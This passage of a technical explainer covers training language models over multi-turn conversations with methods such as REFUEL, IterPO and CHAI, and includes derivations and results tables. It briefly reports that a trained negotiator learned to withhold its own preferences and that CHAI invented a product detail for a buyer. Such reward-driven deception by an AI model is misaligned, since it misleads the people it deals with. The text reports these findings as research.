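For a program, that only takes a lot of computing, because the trainer can copy the program's state and restart it as often as needed. *TCPO* (Liao, Chen and Tang, 2026) does this with AppWorld, a simulated environment for tool-using agents. It saves the simulator's state before a turn, tries alternative actions and restores the state after each one. It scores each alternative immediately, without finishing the task, which keeps later revisions out of the comparison but also misses any later benefit.

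Gao and colleagues note that resets are trivial for language models, because the trainer only has to feed the partial transcript back in. This is true of the model's half of the conversation, but the user has to go back too. A second language model playing the user can do that, but a person who has read a bad answer remembers it and may already have acted on it. The trainer could ask other people to continue from the partial transcript, but they don't have the original user's problem, a landlord who is keeping their money, so they would have to make up the rest.

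Even if a person could completely forget earlier conversations, the 220 turns would take them 3 hours and 40 minutes at one minute per message, and the 550,000 turns would take more than 9,000 hours.

### REFUEL: two endings from one history

Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, uses only one branching point and two endings per conversation. The current policy talks to a simulated user until the conversation ends. The trainer then picks a turn at random, resets to it, has the policy write another reply, and lets that conversation run to the end too. A reward model scores both transcripts. Unusually, REFUEL updates the policy from the two scores without a critic, which earlier multi-turn methods such as ArCHer train alongside the policy.

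In each round, the aim is a new policy whose replies have high Q-values under the old policy but which stays close to the old policy:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\text{old}}(s,a)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}\big).$$

Here $\eta$ sets how far the policy may move in one round. The solution has the exponential form familiar from one-step training, with the Q-value in place of the immediate score:

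$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,a)}}{Z(s)}.$$

The divisor $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would mean adding up a term for every reply the model could possibly write, which nobody can do. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} + \ln Z(s)\right].$$

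Since $Z(s)$ depends on the history and not on the reply, it cancels when we subtract the same equation for a second reply $a'$ to the same history:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} - \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a' \mid s)}\right] = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

The Q-values on the right are unknown, but they are the averages of the two conversations' final rewards, $R$ and $R'$. So REFUEL trains the new policy to make the left side match $R - R'$, by minimising the squared difference over all the pairs. With enough data, least-squares regression settles on the average of its targets, which here is the true difference in Q.

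In the deposit example, the question succeeds and the direct answer fails in 43% of pairs, which gives a target of +1. The reverse happens in 11% of pairs, which gives a target of −1. The remaining 46% are ties. The average target is 0.32, the difference between 0.72 and 0.40. With $\eta = 10$, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.1$ in the earlier calculation, the model again ends up asking in 86% of conversations.

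REFUEL relies on the network to average out the noise after the branching point across thousands of similar histories.

#### What the guarantee requires

Gao and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, at least one of the policies produced along the way comes close to any comparison policy $\pi^*$ that the training data cover. The shortfall in expected reward is at most of the order of

$$H\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}} + H\sqrt{C_s\, C_a\, \varepsilon},$$

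where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the regression. The coverage constant $C_a$ is the largest ratio between the probability that $\pi^*$ gives a reply and the probability that the training policy gives it. $C_s$ is the same ratio for whole histories. Both have to be finite.

If the model never asks questions, $C_a$ is infinite for any policy that does, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that REFUEL will learn to ask them. If the model asks in one of every thousand conversations and $\pi^*$ always asks, $C_a$ is 1,000. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can't explore strategically.

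Coverage gets harder as conversations get longer, although the formula doesn't show this directly. The ratio for a history is the product of the ratios for all the model's earlier replies, because the user's behaviour cancels out. If $\pi^*$ is twice as likely as the training policy to give each of its replies, $C_s$ reaches $2^9 = 512$ by the tenth turn. Together with $C_a = 2$, this multiplies the square root of the regression error by 32, and the $H$ in front multiplies it by another ten. The theorem also assumes that training starts from a uniformly random policy and runs for many rounds, whereas the researchers started from a finished chat model and ran two rounds.

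#### Results by turn

They trained Llama-3-8B, one of Meta's open models, on prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks and general chat. The larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user for up to five turns. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations with the original model's on 500 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won. The first four rows use the same regression loss but differ in which turns they train and who wrote the earlier replies.

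| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn, logged histories | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Last turn, own histories | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Every turn, logged histories | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Every turn, own histories (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, for comparison | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

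Training every turn for its long-run reward adds almost three points to the average, and so does generating the conversation histories with the current policy. Doing both adds five points. When both the histories and the two candidate replies came from the logs, three different algorithms each averaged about 46%, which is worse than no training.

Part of REFUEL's lead may come from training on more long conversations. Over half of the examples with logged histories were one-turn conversations, and only about 3% had five turns. When the policy wrote its own histories, each length made up about a fifth of the data. The comparison between logged and own histories therefore changes both the source of the histories and the mix of conversation lengths.

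REFUEL is weaker on the first turn, where its win rate is 55.2%, compared with 60.0% for last-turn training on logged histories. The same difference in data could explain this, since the logged data contain far more examples of answering an opening message. The lower win rate could also be a worthwhile tradeoff, because a first reply that sets up the rest of the conversation may score lower with GPT-4 at turn one than one that tries to settle everything at once. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

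Llama-3.1-70B remains ahead on average. Gao and colleagues emphasise that their model, with about a ninth of the parameters, overtakes it in long conversations. Their model leads by 4.2 points at turn four and 3.2 points at turn five, but with 500 test conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so these leads are suggestive at best.

The simulated user also had no problem to solve. The researchers gave it the dialogue so far and told it to write the question it would ask next. This tests whether a model can keep giving good answers over several turns, but gives little evidence of whether it can work towards a goal that takes several turns to reach.

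In the researchers' simplified version with fixed questions, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons on UltraInteract, against 73.4% for last-turn training with the model's own histories. Training every turn on logged histories won only 34.4%, well below the untrained model, although the same method reached 78.6% on Anthropic's dialogues. Optimising for future turns can therefore make a model worse when the histories come from another model, but nobody has explained why this happened on one dataset and not the other.

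### What can stand in for a critic?

REFUEL uses a second ending to evaluate a turn. Other methods published in 2026 also work without a critic, but they use different information to evaluate a turn. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids extra endings by checking how close the model is to a known answer. The table compares four of these methods with GRPO on the same base model. The scores come from different benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a row.

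| Method | What replaces the critic | What it requires | Test | GRPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTPO | Average outcome of several endings from one saved turn | A task that can restart midway | Maths and question answering with tools | 53.7 | 61.7 |
| AT2PO | Outcomes passed back up a tree of branches | A task that can restart midway | Questions needing several searches | 46.0 | 48.8 |
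| TRACE | A frozen model's probability of the right answer | A short, known answer | Web research | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| MICA | A judge's rating of the user's state after each reply | A reliable judge at every turn | Emotional support | 73.6 | 84.2 |

RTPO trains on turns in reverse order. It takes a saved attempt, generates several alternatives for the last turn, updates the policy, and moves back one turn. By the time it reaches an early turn, the policy that completes each alternative has already improved at later turns, so a good early move is less likely to end in failure because of a late mistake.

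RTPO scores eight points higher than GRPO, or about 15% of GRPO's score. The RTPO paper's abstract reports the improvement as 21.5%, which is RTPO's relative gain over the untrained model (66.8%) minus GRPO's (45.3%). Part of the eight-point difference is unrelated to credit assignment, because RTPO also fixes a bug in which the model writes its replies from a shortened history but trains on the full one. In a test on four maths benchmarks where every method had the full history, RTPO averaged 79.1, against 78.2 for the best of three other turn- or tree-based methods.

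The gain from better credit assignment also looks small in AT2PO. Zong and colleagues started with randomly chosen tree branches and GRPO's usual update, which scored 45.4, then added their changes one at a time. Limiting the size of updates per turn instead of per token added 2.3 points, choosing uncertain turns for branching added 0.6, and giving each turn its own credit added 0.5.

The full method credits each turn with the average outcome of the branches below it. This is odd in theory, because subtracting the value of the preceding turn should give something closer to the advantage. Yet the version with subtraction scored only 45.8, three points less than the full method. A likely reason is that most turns in a sparse tree have only one continuation. Such a turn has the same value as the one that follows it, so the subtraction leaves zero for the following turn and the model learns nothing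 from it.

TRACE needs no branches. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript and computes the probability of the correct answer, which the trainer knows. Tao and colleagues take the average negative log-probability per token, plus a small constant, as the gap $d_k$ that remains after $k$ calls. The credit for the next call is

$$\delta_k = \ln \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

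A call that halves the gap earns 0.69, whether the gap was large or small, and one that finds nothing earns zero. The credits add up to $\ln(d_0/d_T)$, where $T$ is the number of calls, so an agent can't collect more by adding useless steps. Each call also receives part of the credit for the next two, because a search often helps only when the agent opens one of the results. Training still uses the usual GRPO signal from the final answer as well.

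On one benchmark, GRPO scored 30.0 with a four-billion-parameter model, a simpler version of the credit that used raw changes in log-probability scored 32.4, and the log-ratio version scored 35.5. With too long a look-ahead, the score dropped to 28.9. Each score comes from a single training run. The larger limitation is that the method needs a known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would carry over directly to long or open-ended outputs, and most conversations have no correct final sentence whose probability a model could track.

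MICA is the only one of the four built for conversations with a user. A language model plays someone in distress. After each reply, a second model rates how far that person's needs remain unmet on three scales, for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy. Together the three ratings give a distance from the point where all needs are met, and the reward for a reply is the amount by which it shortens that distance. Because each reply has its own reward, leaving out the rewards from earlier replies when judging a later one does reduce noise.

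MICA combines two signals with equal weight. The first compares a reply's immediate reward with the rewards of all replies in the group. The second compares the reply's discounted future rewards with those of the other conversations at the same turn number. Conversations at the same turn number can be in different states, so some of the effect of earlier turns remains. But MICA needs no resets, and four complete conversations per prompt are enough.

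The comparison with GRPO is unusually clean because GRPO received the same ratings, added up over the conversation. The 32-billion-parameter model in the table started at 68.9. A seven-billion-parameter model went from 15.7 to 28.2 with GRPO and to 58.2 with MICA, averaged over three runs. So assigning each rating to the reply it was given for made a large difference. But the test uses the same three-scale framework as the training, though with different models playing the user and the judge. On two other tests of emotional intelligence, the larger model scored only about one point higher with MICA than with GRPO.

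Zhang and colleagues swapped in two other judges during training and found that the main score changed by less than three points, so the method doesn't depend on one particular judge. But all three judges were language models rating a simulated person, so their agreement doesn't show that they would rate a real person correctly. Zhang and colleagues say their main limitation is that the method needs feedback at every turn, which is hard to get in many real settings.

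## How can a Q-function turn a long conversation back into one-step training?

To estimate how a reply affects the rest of a conversation, REFUEL runs the rest twice. A trainer can instead fit a Q-function to finished conversations and use it as the reward model in ordinary one-step training. The policy writes one reply to a logged history, the Q-function returns a score that includes the reply's expected effect on later turns, and the episode ends. If the Q-function is accurate, an old theorem guarantees that this training improves whole conversations.

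### From better replies to better conversations

Call the old policy $\pi$ and the new one $\pi'$. Suppose that in every state, the new policy's replies have at least the old policy's average Q-value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \ge V^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

By the policy improvement theorem, $V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^{\pi}(s)$ in every state, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one over whole conversations. This needs a proof because $Q^{\pi}$ measures the expected return when the old policy writes every reply after the current one, whereas the new policy will write those replies too.

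The proof replaces the old policy's replies one turn at a time. A conversation in which the old policy writes everything is worth $V^{\pi}(s_1)$ on average. Let the new policy write only the first reply. By assumption, the value stays the same or rises. Now let it write the second reply too. The assumption holds in whatever state the user's answer has produced, so again the value can't fall. After $H$ replacements, the new policy writes every reply, and no replacement has lowered the value. The first two look like this:

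$$\begin{aligned} V^{\pi}(s_1) &\le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[Q^{\pi}(s_1,a_1)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[r_1 + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_2)\big] \\ &\le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[r_1 + \gamma Q^{\pi}(s_2,a_2)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 V^{\pi}(s_3)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

If conversations have no maximum length, the proof needs a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. After $k$ replacements, the part the old policy still writes has weight $\gamma^k$, which shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows.

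In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Kakade and Langford introduced what researchers now call the performance difference lemma, which gives the exact size of the change:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

An advantage is the average TD residual, $r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$. When we add up the advantages along a conversation, every value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave the total reward under the new policy minus $V^{\pi}(s_1)$. In the deposit example, a policy that always asks gains 0.256 at the first turn and nothing at the second, where it behaves like the old one, so its value is $0.464 + 0.256 = 0.72$.

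This formula averages the old policy's advantages over histories that the new policy reaches, so covariate shift is a risk here too.

### IterPO

Jiang and colleagues at Meta based a training method, IterPO, on this theorem. They had in mind an assistant that drafts messages for a business's sales staff, who can send, edit or ignore each draft. The reward comes if the customer does something like buy a product or leave contact details. The first version of their paper, from November 2025, used PPO and had no experiments. A later revision uses GRPO and adds some experiments.

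Each round has four steps:

1. Deploy the current policy and log a batch of conversations.
2. Label every reply with its Monte Carlo return. If a conversation ends at its third turn with a reward of 0.8, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the three replies get 0.648, 0.72 and 0.8.
3. Fit a Q-function to these labels. It works like a reward model but learns from numerical returns instead of comparisons between replies.
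4. Use each logged history as a prompt for one-step training. The policy writes eight new replies, the Q-function scores them, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. No user has to answer any of them.

The next round starts with new conversations and a new Q-function. In the experiments, the Q-function is a small two-layer network on top of a frozen, compressed copy of the policy model. Only the small network needs training, which saves a lot of memory.

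Assigning credit with GRPO is easier here than with whole conversations because all eight replies follow the same history, so earlier turns can't affect their ranking. The group's average score estimates V, so a reply's score minus that average estimates its advantage. Luck and later replies also affect the scores less, because the Q-function has learned from many conversations and averages over their outcomes.

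Jiang and colleagues point out that alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it is an existing reinforcement learning method called policy iteration. Their contribution is to show that developers can use it for conversations with the one-step RLHF software they already have.

The Q-function can score any number of new replies without running more conversations, but it can't add information that the logs lack. If 400 conversations contain five replies each, the trainer gets 2,000 labels but only 400 outcomes, because each conversation's labels all come from one result. Those 400 outcomes are far too few to detect a 2-point difference between two replies in isolation, so IterPO, like REFUEL, relies on the network to pool evidence from similar conversations.

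### When a good question looks like a bad one

Q-values depend on what the current policy does next. Suppose that the model in the deposit example succeeds only 40% of the time once it has the detail, instead of 80%. Asking is then worth $0.90 \times 0.40 = 0.36$, slightly less than the 0.40 for answering at once. The Q-function is correct here, because asking does solve fewer problems with this policy. Some users leave, and the detail doesn't improve the model's success rate with those who stay.

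With exact Q-values for every state, the problem goes away after two rounds. In the first round, the policy stops asking, but it also learns how to use the detail in conversations where it already has that detail. Asking is now worth 0.72, so the policy starts asking again in the second round. More generally, if the policy switches to the reply with the highest Q-value in every state each round, the last turn is optimal after one round, the last two turns after two rounds, and so on, so a conversation of $H$ turns needs at most $H$ rounds.

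The second round may never happen with logged conversations. If the policy has stopped asking questions, the new logs contain none, so we can't learn from them that asking has become worthwhile.

How quickly the policy stops asking the question therefore matters. Suppose it asks in 20% of conversations, and the update has a KL penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one. With $\beta = 0.1$, Q-values of 0.36 for asking and 0.40 for not asking reduce the rate only to 14%, so the policy will still ask in about 57 of the next 400 conversations. If the model has meanwhile learned to use the detail 80% of the time, their average return will be about 0.72, and the next update will raise the rate of asking to 80%. With $\beta = 0.01$, the first update cuts the rate to below 0.5%, or about two conversations in 400, which is too few to estimate the return from asking reliably.

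The first update might also go in the opposite direction by chance. With 80 questions and 320 direct answers, the difference between the average returns has a standard error of about 0.06, larger than the true gap of 0.04.

Kakade and Langford found a more extreme trap in a problem with only two states. Ordinary policy-gradient learning made the policy stay more often in one state, so it had fewer visits to the second state to learn from. The share of time spent in the second state fell from 20% to about one part in ten million, and progress stalled for a very long time. Their solution was to start episodes from a wider range of states. For conversations, this would mean starting from histories in which the user has already supplied the detail, which again requires someone to play the user from that point.

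Jiang and colleagues suggest varying the model's behaviour while collecting data, for example by telling it to choose its tone, emoji use and reply length at random. But if the altered behaviour lasts for the whole conversation, the returns reflect the altered policy and need an off-policy correction. A trainer could avoid this by changing only one reply and letting the current policy write the rest. The return after the changed reply would then be a fair sample of its Q-value, but the trainer would have to discard the labels for earlier turns.

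### Six negotiation games

The experiments use Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on both sides of six negotiation games. Training changes only one of the two negotiators.

| Game | What they negotiate | Reward for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | The price of an item it is selling | Sale price divided by asking price |
| Ultimatum | How to divide a sum of money | Its share divided by half the sum |
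| Deal or No Deal | Who gets which books, hats and balls | Value of its items divided by half the total |
| CaSiNo | Food, water and firewood for a camping trip | Value of its supplies divided by half the total |
| Job Interview | Pay, holidays and three other terms, with the model as recruiter | Weighted score from 0 to 1 |
| Alliance | Five terms of a building project | Points divided by 50, if above a private minimum |

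A negotiation that ends without a deal receives no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a quick deal is worth more than a slow one on the same terms. In each of four rounds, the current policy held 400 conversations, four in each of 100 scenarios. The researchers repeated every run with three random seeds. A four-round run took between 3 and 27 hours on two GPUs.

They compared IterPO with several alternatives that used the same number of conversations. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the conversations that ended in a deal. KTO, which learns from good and bad examples without pairing them, labels every reply by whether its conversation ended in a deal. Multi-turn PPO trains a critic on each logged batch, and ArCHer trains one on replayed conversations from all rounds so far. ArCHer-LC is ArCHer with IterPO's critic design.

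One-step GRPO is the most useful comparison because it is IterPO with $\gamma$ set to 0, so a reply gets credit only if it closes the deal in the same turn.

The table gives the average discounted return after the fourth round, on 100 scenarios per game that the researchers kept out of training.

| Method | Craigslist | Ultimatum | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Job Interview | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
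| Untrained model | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| KTO | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.55 | **0.54** | 0.29 | **0.60** |
| Multi-turn PPO | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| ArCHer | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| ArCHer-LC | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| One-step GRPO | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
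| IterPO | **0.55** | **0.99** | **0.70** | 0.45 | **0.35** | 0.51 |

IterPO has the highest return in four games, though it beats one-step GRPO by only 0.01 on Craigslist. On CaSiNo, it ties with one-step GRPO and scores well below KTO and ArCHer.

IterPO barely beats the untrained model on Alliance, but this depends on which round we look at. In their main comparison, Jiang and colleagues use each method's best round, chosen by its returns on the training scenarios. By those returns, IterPO leads in five games, including Alliance, where it reached 0.71 before falling to 0.66 in the last round. This comparison is reasonable because a trainer can keep the best round. But the theorem implies that the return should never fall from one round to the next, as it did on Alliance.

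KTO may lead on CaSiNo because its training focuses on reaching a deal at all. The untrained model reached a deal in only 66% of negotiations, the lowest rate of the six games, and IterPO raised this to just 75.5%. KTO gives successful and failed conversations equal total weight, so it learns a lot from the rarer kind. The researchers repeated the comparison with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which almost never reached a good deal on CaSiNo before training. KTO raised its return from 0.02 to 0.23, while IterPO raised it only to 0.06.

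The supposedly held-out test for Ultimatum repeats versions of the game from training, because there are only 15, made from five sums of money and three limits on the number of rounds. ArCHer's results there are also strange, with a last-round return of 0.67 on the training scenarios and 0.91 on the test scenarios, even though both sets consist of the same 15 versions.

### How much of the gain comes from looking ahead?

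One-step GRPO uses the same Q-network, policy updates and number of conversations as IterPO, so the difference in their results should come from IterPO counting later rewards. With Qwen, this difference is mostly small. IterPO is ahead by 0.07 on Job Interview and 0.05 on Ultimatum but behind by 0.04 on Alliance, and all three gaps are less than two standard errors.

Deal or No Deal has the only large gap, 0.70 for IterPO against 0.36 for one-step GRPO. The one-step runs varied widely there, with a standard error of 0.14 across three seeds. In its best round, one-step GRPO had a return of 0.60 on the training scenarios, compared with 0.64 for IterPO, so most of the final gap came from one-step training getting worse in later rounds. Looking ahead may have prevented the same decline in IterPO, but three seeds aren't enough to be confident.

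The results with Llama are stronger. In each method's best round, IterPO scored 0.83 on Alliance (standard error 0.08) and one-step GRPO scored 0.43 (standard error 0.10). On Job Interview, IterPO scored 0.40 and one-step GRPO scored 0.27. On the other four games, the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.10.

However, Alliance may be easier than it looks. The game's generator gives both sides their highest score for the first option on every issue, although each side is told that the other probably wants something different. A model could therefore learn to do very well by always proposing the first option, without finding out anything about its partner.

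The conversations are also short. After a scripted opening, each can have at most ten messages, five of them from the trained model. By the fourth round, most games averaged three to five messages, including the opening, which leaves the model with one or two decisions. This probably explains the near tie on Craigslist, where the average number of negotiation rounds fell from 2.23 to 1.00. If almost every deal closes after one offer, a Q-function has little to predict beyond the current turn.

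In five of the six games, the scripted opening also includes a question about what the other side wants or thinks is fair. The model therefore didn't have to discover that asking a question early helps later, which is where one-step training should do worst.

The transcripts do show better bargaining. In one Deal or No Deal scenario, the trained side valued books and balls at 2 points each and the hat at nothing, while its partner mainly wanted the hat. Before training, both sides stated their preferences but got lost calculating scores and never reached a deal. After training, the model immediately offered its partner the hat and one ball, keeping the three books and the other ball. Each side scored 8 out of 10 points.

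Jiang and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, compare 300 pairs of conversations per game from before and after training. In Deal or No Deal, the trained model used information from its partner in 91% of conversations, up from 83%, but revealed the values of its own items in 57%, down from 71%. When it played the recruiter, it revealed how much each issue mattered to it in 11% of conversations, down from 25%. The reward covered only the model's own side of the deal, so training encouraged it to keep useful information to itself.

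### Errors in Q and replies missing from the logs

The policy improvement theorem requires exact Q-values, but a fitted Q-function always has errors. Suppose that every estimate is within $\varepsilon_Q$ of the true value. A reply may then be worse than it looks by $\varepsilon_Q$, and the reply it replaces may be better than it looks by the same amount, so a change that seems harmless can cost $2\varepsilon_Q$ at every turn. Jiang and colleagues prove that

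$$V^{\pi'}(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) - \delta - 2\varepsilon_Q\big],$$

where $\delta$ is how far the optimiser falls short of the best possible policy. The average is over the states that the new policy visits, with later turns counting for less.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor in front is 10. If every Q-value is within 0.05 of the truth and the optimiser is perfect, the policy could in theory lose up to 1.0, which is the whole difference between success and failure in the deposit example. A discount factor closer to 1 suits longer conversations but makes the bound weaker. In the experiments, $\beta$ is also 0, which removes the only positive term. The bound then limits how much worse the new policy can be but doesn't guarantee any improvement. Real errors partly cancel, so this worst case is unlikely, but the theorem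 alone isn't enough reason to trust a fitted Q-function.

The errors are unlikely to cancel completely, because training favours replies with high estimates. Suppose eight candidate replies all have a true Q-value of 0.50, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.57 on average, and the policy will learn to prefer that reply even though it is no better than the others. GRPO in its usual form makes this worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation, so even tiny differences between estimates produce a full-sized update.

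Fitting the Q-function to logged replies also keeps its average error low only for replies like those in the logs. The policies in these experiments used a common sampling setting that considers only the most likely next tokens, up to a total probability of 90%. A question can't appear in the logs if its first token was excluded. The Q-function will still produce a value for that question, but only as a guess based on other replies.

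Repeatedly redeploying the policy corrects these mistakes much better when the Q-function overrates a reply than when it underrates one. The new policy uses an overrated reply more often, so its poor results show up in the next batch. It uses an underrated reply less often, so the evidence that could correct the estimate becomes rarer.

Smaller updates reduce both problems. Kakade and Langford proposed mixing the two policies,

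$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi',$$

so that $\pi'$ chooses only a fraction $\alpha$ of the actions. If $\alpha$ is small, the mixture mostly visits the same states as the old policy. It improves as long as $\pi'$ is better on average over those states, whereas a full switch to $\pi'$ is guaranteed to help only if $\pi'$ is at least as good in every state. But the step that their theorem certifies as safe is tiny. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an average advantage of a tenth of the maximum reward, $\alpha$ is 0.0025, so the new policy would write only one reply in 400. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) extends this approach to approximate value functions. It gives a bound that a trainer can compute if the estimated values are sure not to exceed the true ones, but an ordinary regression on noisy returns can't ensure this.

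The theory supports collecting new conversations after each update. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) shows that a single cautious improvement, using the Q-function of the policy that produced the data, is covered by the guarantees from Kakade and Langford's line of work. The paper reports no known similar guarantee for methods that improve a policy several times on the same data. Each further improvement needs Q-values for a policy that hasn't yet generated any conversations.

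All of these results assume that users respond to a given reply the same way before and after the update. This is true by design in the negotiation games, because the partner is a frozen copy of Qwen in both training and testing. On Craigslist, the trained seller made fewer concessions and offered to split the difference in 9% of negotiations, down from 31%, and still closed about 98% of its sales. Human buyers might react differently to a seller that concedes so little, especially if they have dealt with it before.

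## Can a value function learn from old conversations and from other people's?

IterPO and PPO both need new conversations in every round, because after an update the old returns come from a policy no longer in use. In *ArCHer*, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) found that PPO improved steadily on Twenty Questions, a guessing game, only with at least 1,024 new games for each update. With a simulated partner, this takes computing time. With human partners and five-minute games, each update would take 85 hours of people's time.

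Many organisations already have large records of conversations held by earlier models or by their own teachers, sales staff and support agents. Offline reinforcement learning trains a model on these records without holding new conversations. Researchers have mostly used TD learning for this, because it can learn from conversations that ended badly and combine what different people did well.

### Joining the good parts of different conversations

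Levine, who co-authored most of the methods below, imagines a technical-support service in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*. One expert is friendly and calms angry customers, but often fails to fix the fault. Another is better at fixing faults but has no charm. An angry customer with a difficult fault needs both kinds of help, and perhaps no logged conversation contains both.

In an invented example, each expert has handled half of the angry customers. The friendly expert calms 80% of them, then fixes the fault for 20% of the calm ones and none of the others. The technical expert calms 20%, then fixes the fault for 70% of the calm ones and 10% of the others. The friendly expert succeeds in 16% of conversations and the technical expert in 22%. If we imitate only the successful conversations, we will mostly copy the technical expert's opening, which appears in 22 of every 38 successes.

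A TD target for an opening uses the value of the state it leads to, whoever was speaking. Across both experts' logs, 30% of calm customers get their fault fixed, compared with 8% of angry ones. The friendly opening is then worth $0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.08 = 0.256$, already about twice as much as the technical opening. We can also assume that the best logged reply follows each opening, instead of the average one.

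| How we value the opening | Friendly | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo return | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| TD, average logged reply afterwards | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| TD, best logged reply afterwards | 0.58 | 0.22 |

A policy can open like the friendly expert and then work like the technical one, which researchers call stitching. Such a policy solves 58% of these cases, while each expert solved less than a quarter.

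Stitching works here only because we treated all calm customers as being in the same state. If the state is the full transcript, the two experts' conversations have no state in common after the first reply, and exact TD learning would give 0.16 and 0.22 again. So stitching depends on the network recognising that two different transcripts both show a calm customer. Levine hopes that pretraining provides this ability, since a model that predicts what people type should already represent things like a customer's mood.

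The network could also mistakenly treat different states as the same. For example, the technical expert's customers may have stayed calm because their faults were easy to fix. The 70% success rate then won't carry over to customers whom the friendly expert has calmed, and the transcript may not show the difference between the two groups.

### CHAI and the problem of replies nobody wrote

Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *CHAI*, applied the idea to second-hand sales. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, on human negotiations about 6,682 Craigslist advertisements and then froze it. They trained a separate small network on the same negotiations as the Q-function. To answer a buyer, the frozen model generates five candidate messages, the system pairs each with five possible prices, and the Q-function scores all 25 combinations. Higher-scoring combinations are more likely to become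 the reply.

To get the benefit of stitching, the Q-function's target uses the best next reply,

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Taking the maximum causes trouble when all the data are old. The network has learned values only for replies in the logs, so its estimates for other replies can be badly wrong. Some will be far too high, and the maximum selects those.

In the IterPO example, picking the highest of eight noisy estimates inflated the value by about 0.07. TD learning then copies the inflated value into the target for the previous turn, where another maximum adds to it. In a five-turn conversation without discounting, four such maxima can inflate the target for the opening reply by about 0.28. Monte Carlo returns don't use a maximum, so they don't accumulate these errors.

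Offline, there are also no new conversations to expose the overrated replies.

All three versions of CHAI take the maximum only over candidate replies that the frozen model wrote, which at least resemble things a seller would say. The second version adds conservative Q-learning, a penalty that lowers the Q-values of replies outside the logs relative to those in them. The third also keeps its price offers close to those of human sellers.

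The three versions performed about equally well against five simulated buyers, earning between 0.65 and 0.67 of the asking price on average, with a failed sale counted as zero. The frozen model alone earned 0.21. The best earlier system earned 0.66, but it needed hand-written categories of things a negotiator might say.

Sixteen people also negotiated twice with each of three sellers and rated the conversations for fluency, coherence, relevance and human-likeness. CHAI scored 15.8 out of 20, the frozen model 12.8 and one of the earlier systems 11.3. These ratings don't measure whether CHAI got good prices from people. In one sample conversation, CHAI told a buyer that it had used a phone for "just a month", a detail that wasn't in the advertisement. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reward encourages CHAI to be truthful.

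The frozen model also limits what CHAI can learn. If only 3% of that model's replies contain a question, a set of five candidates will include one only 14% of the time, however highly the Q-function rates questions.

### ILQL and the expectile loss

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, found a way to approximate the maximum without scoring any unseen replies during training. Their method, ILQL, treats each token as an action. It borrows a loss from implicit Q-learning, an offline method that researchers had developed outside language. The loss trains $V$ on the Q-values of actions that appear in the logs:

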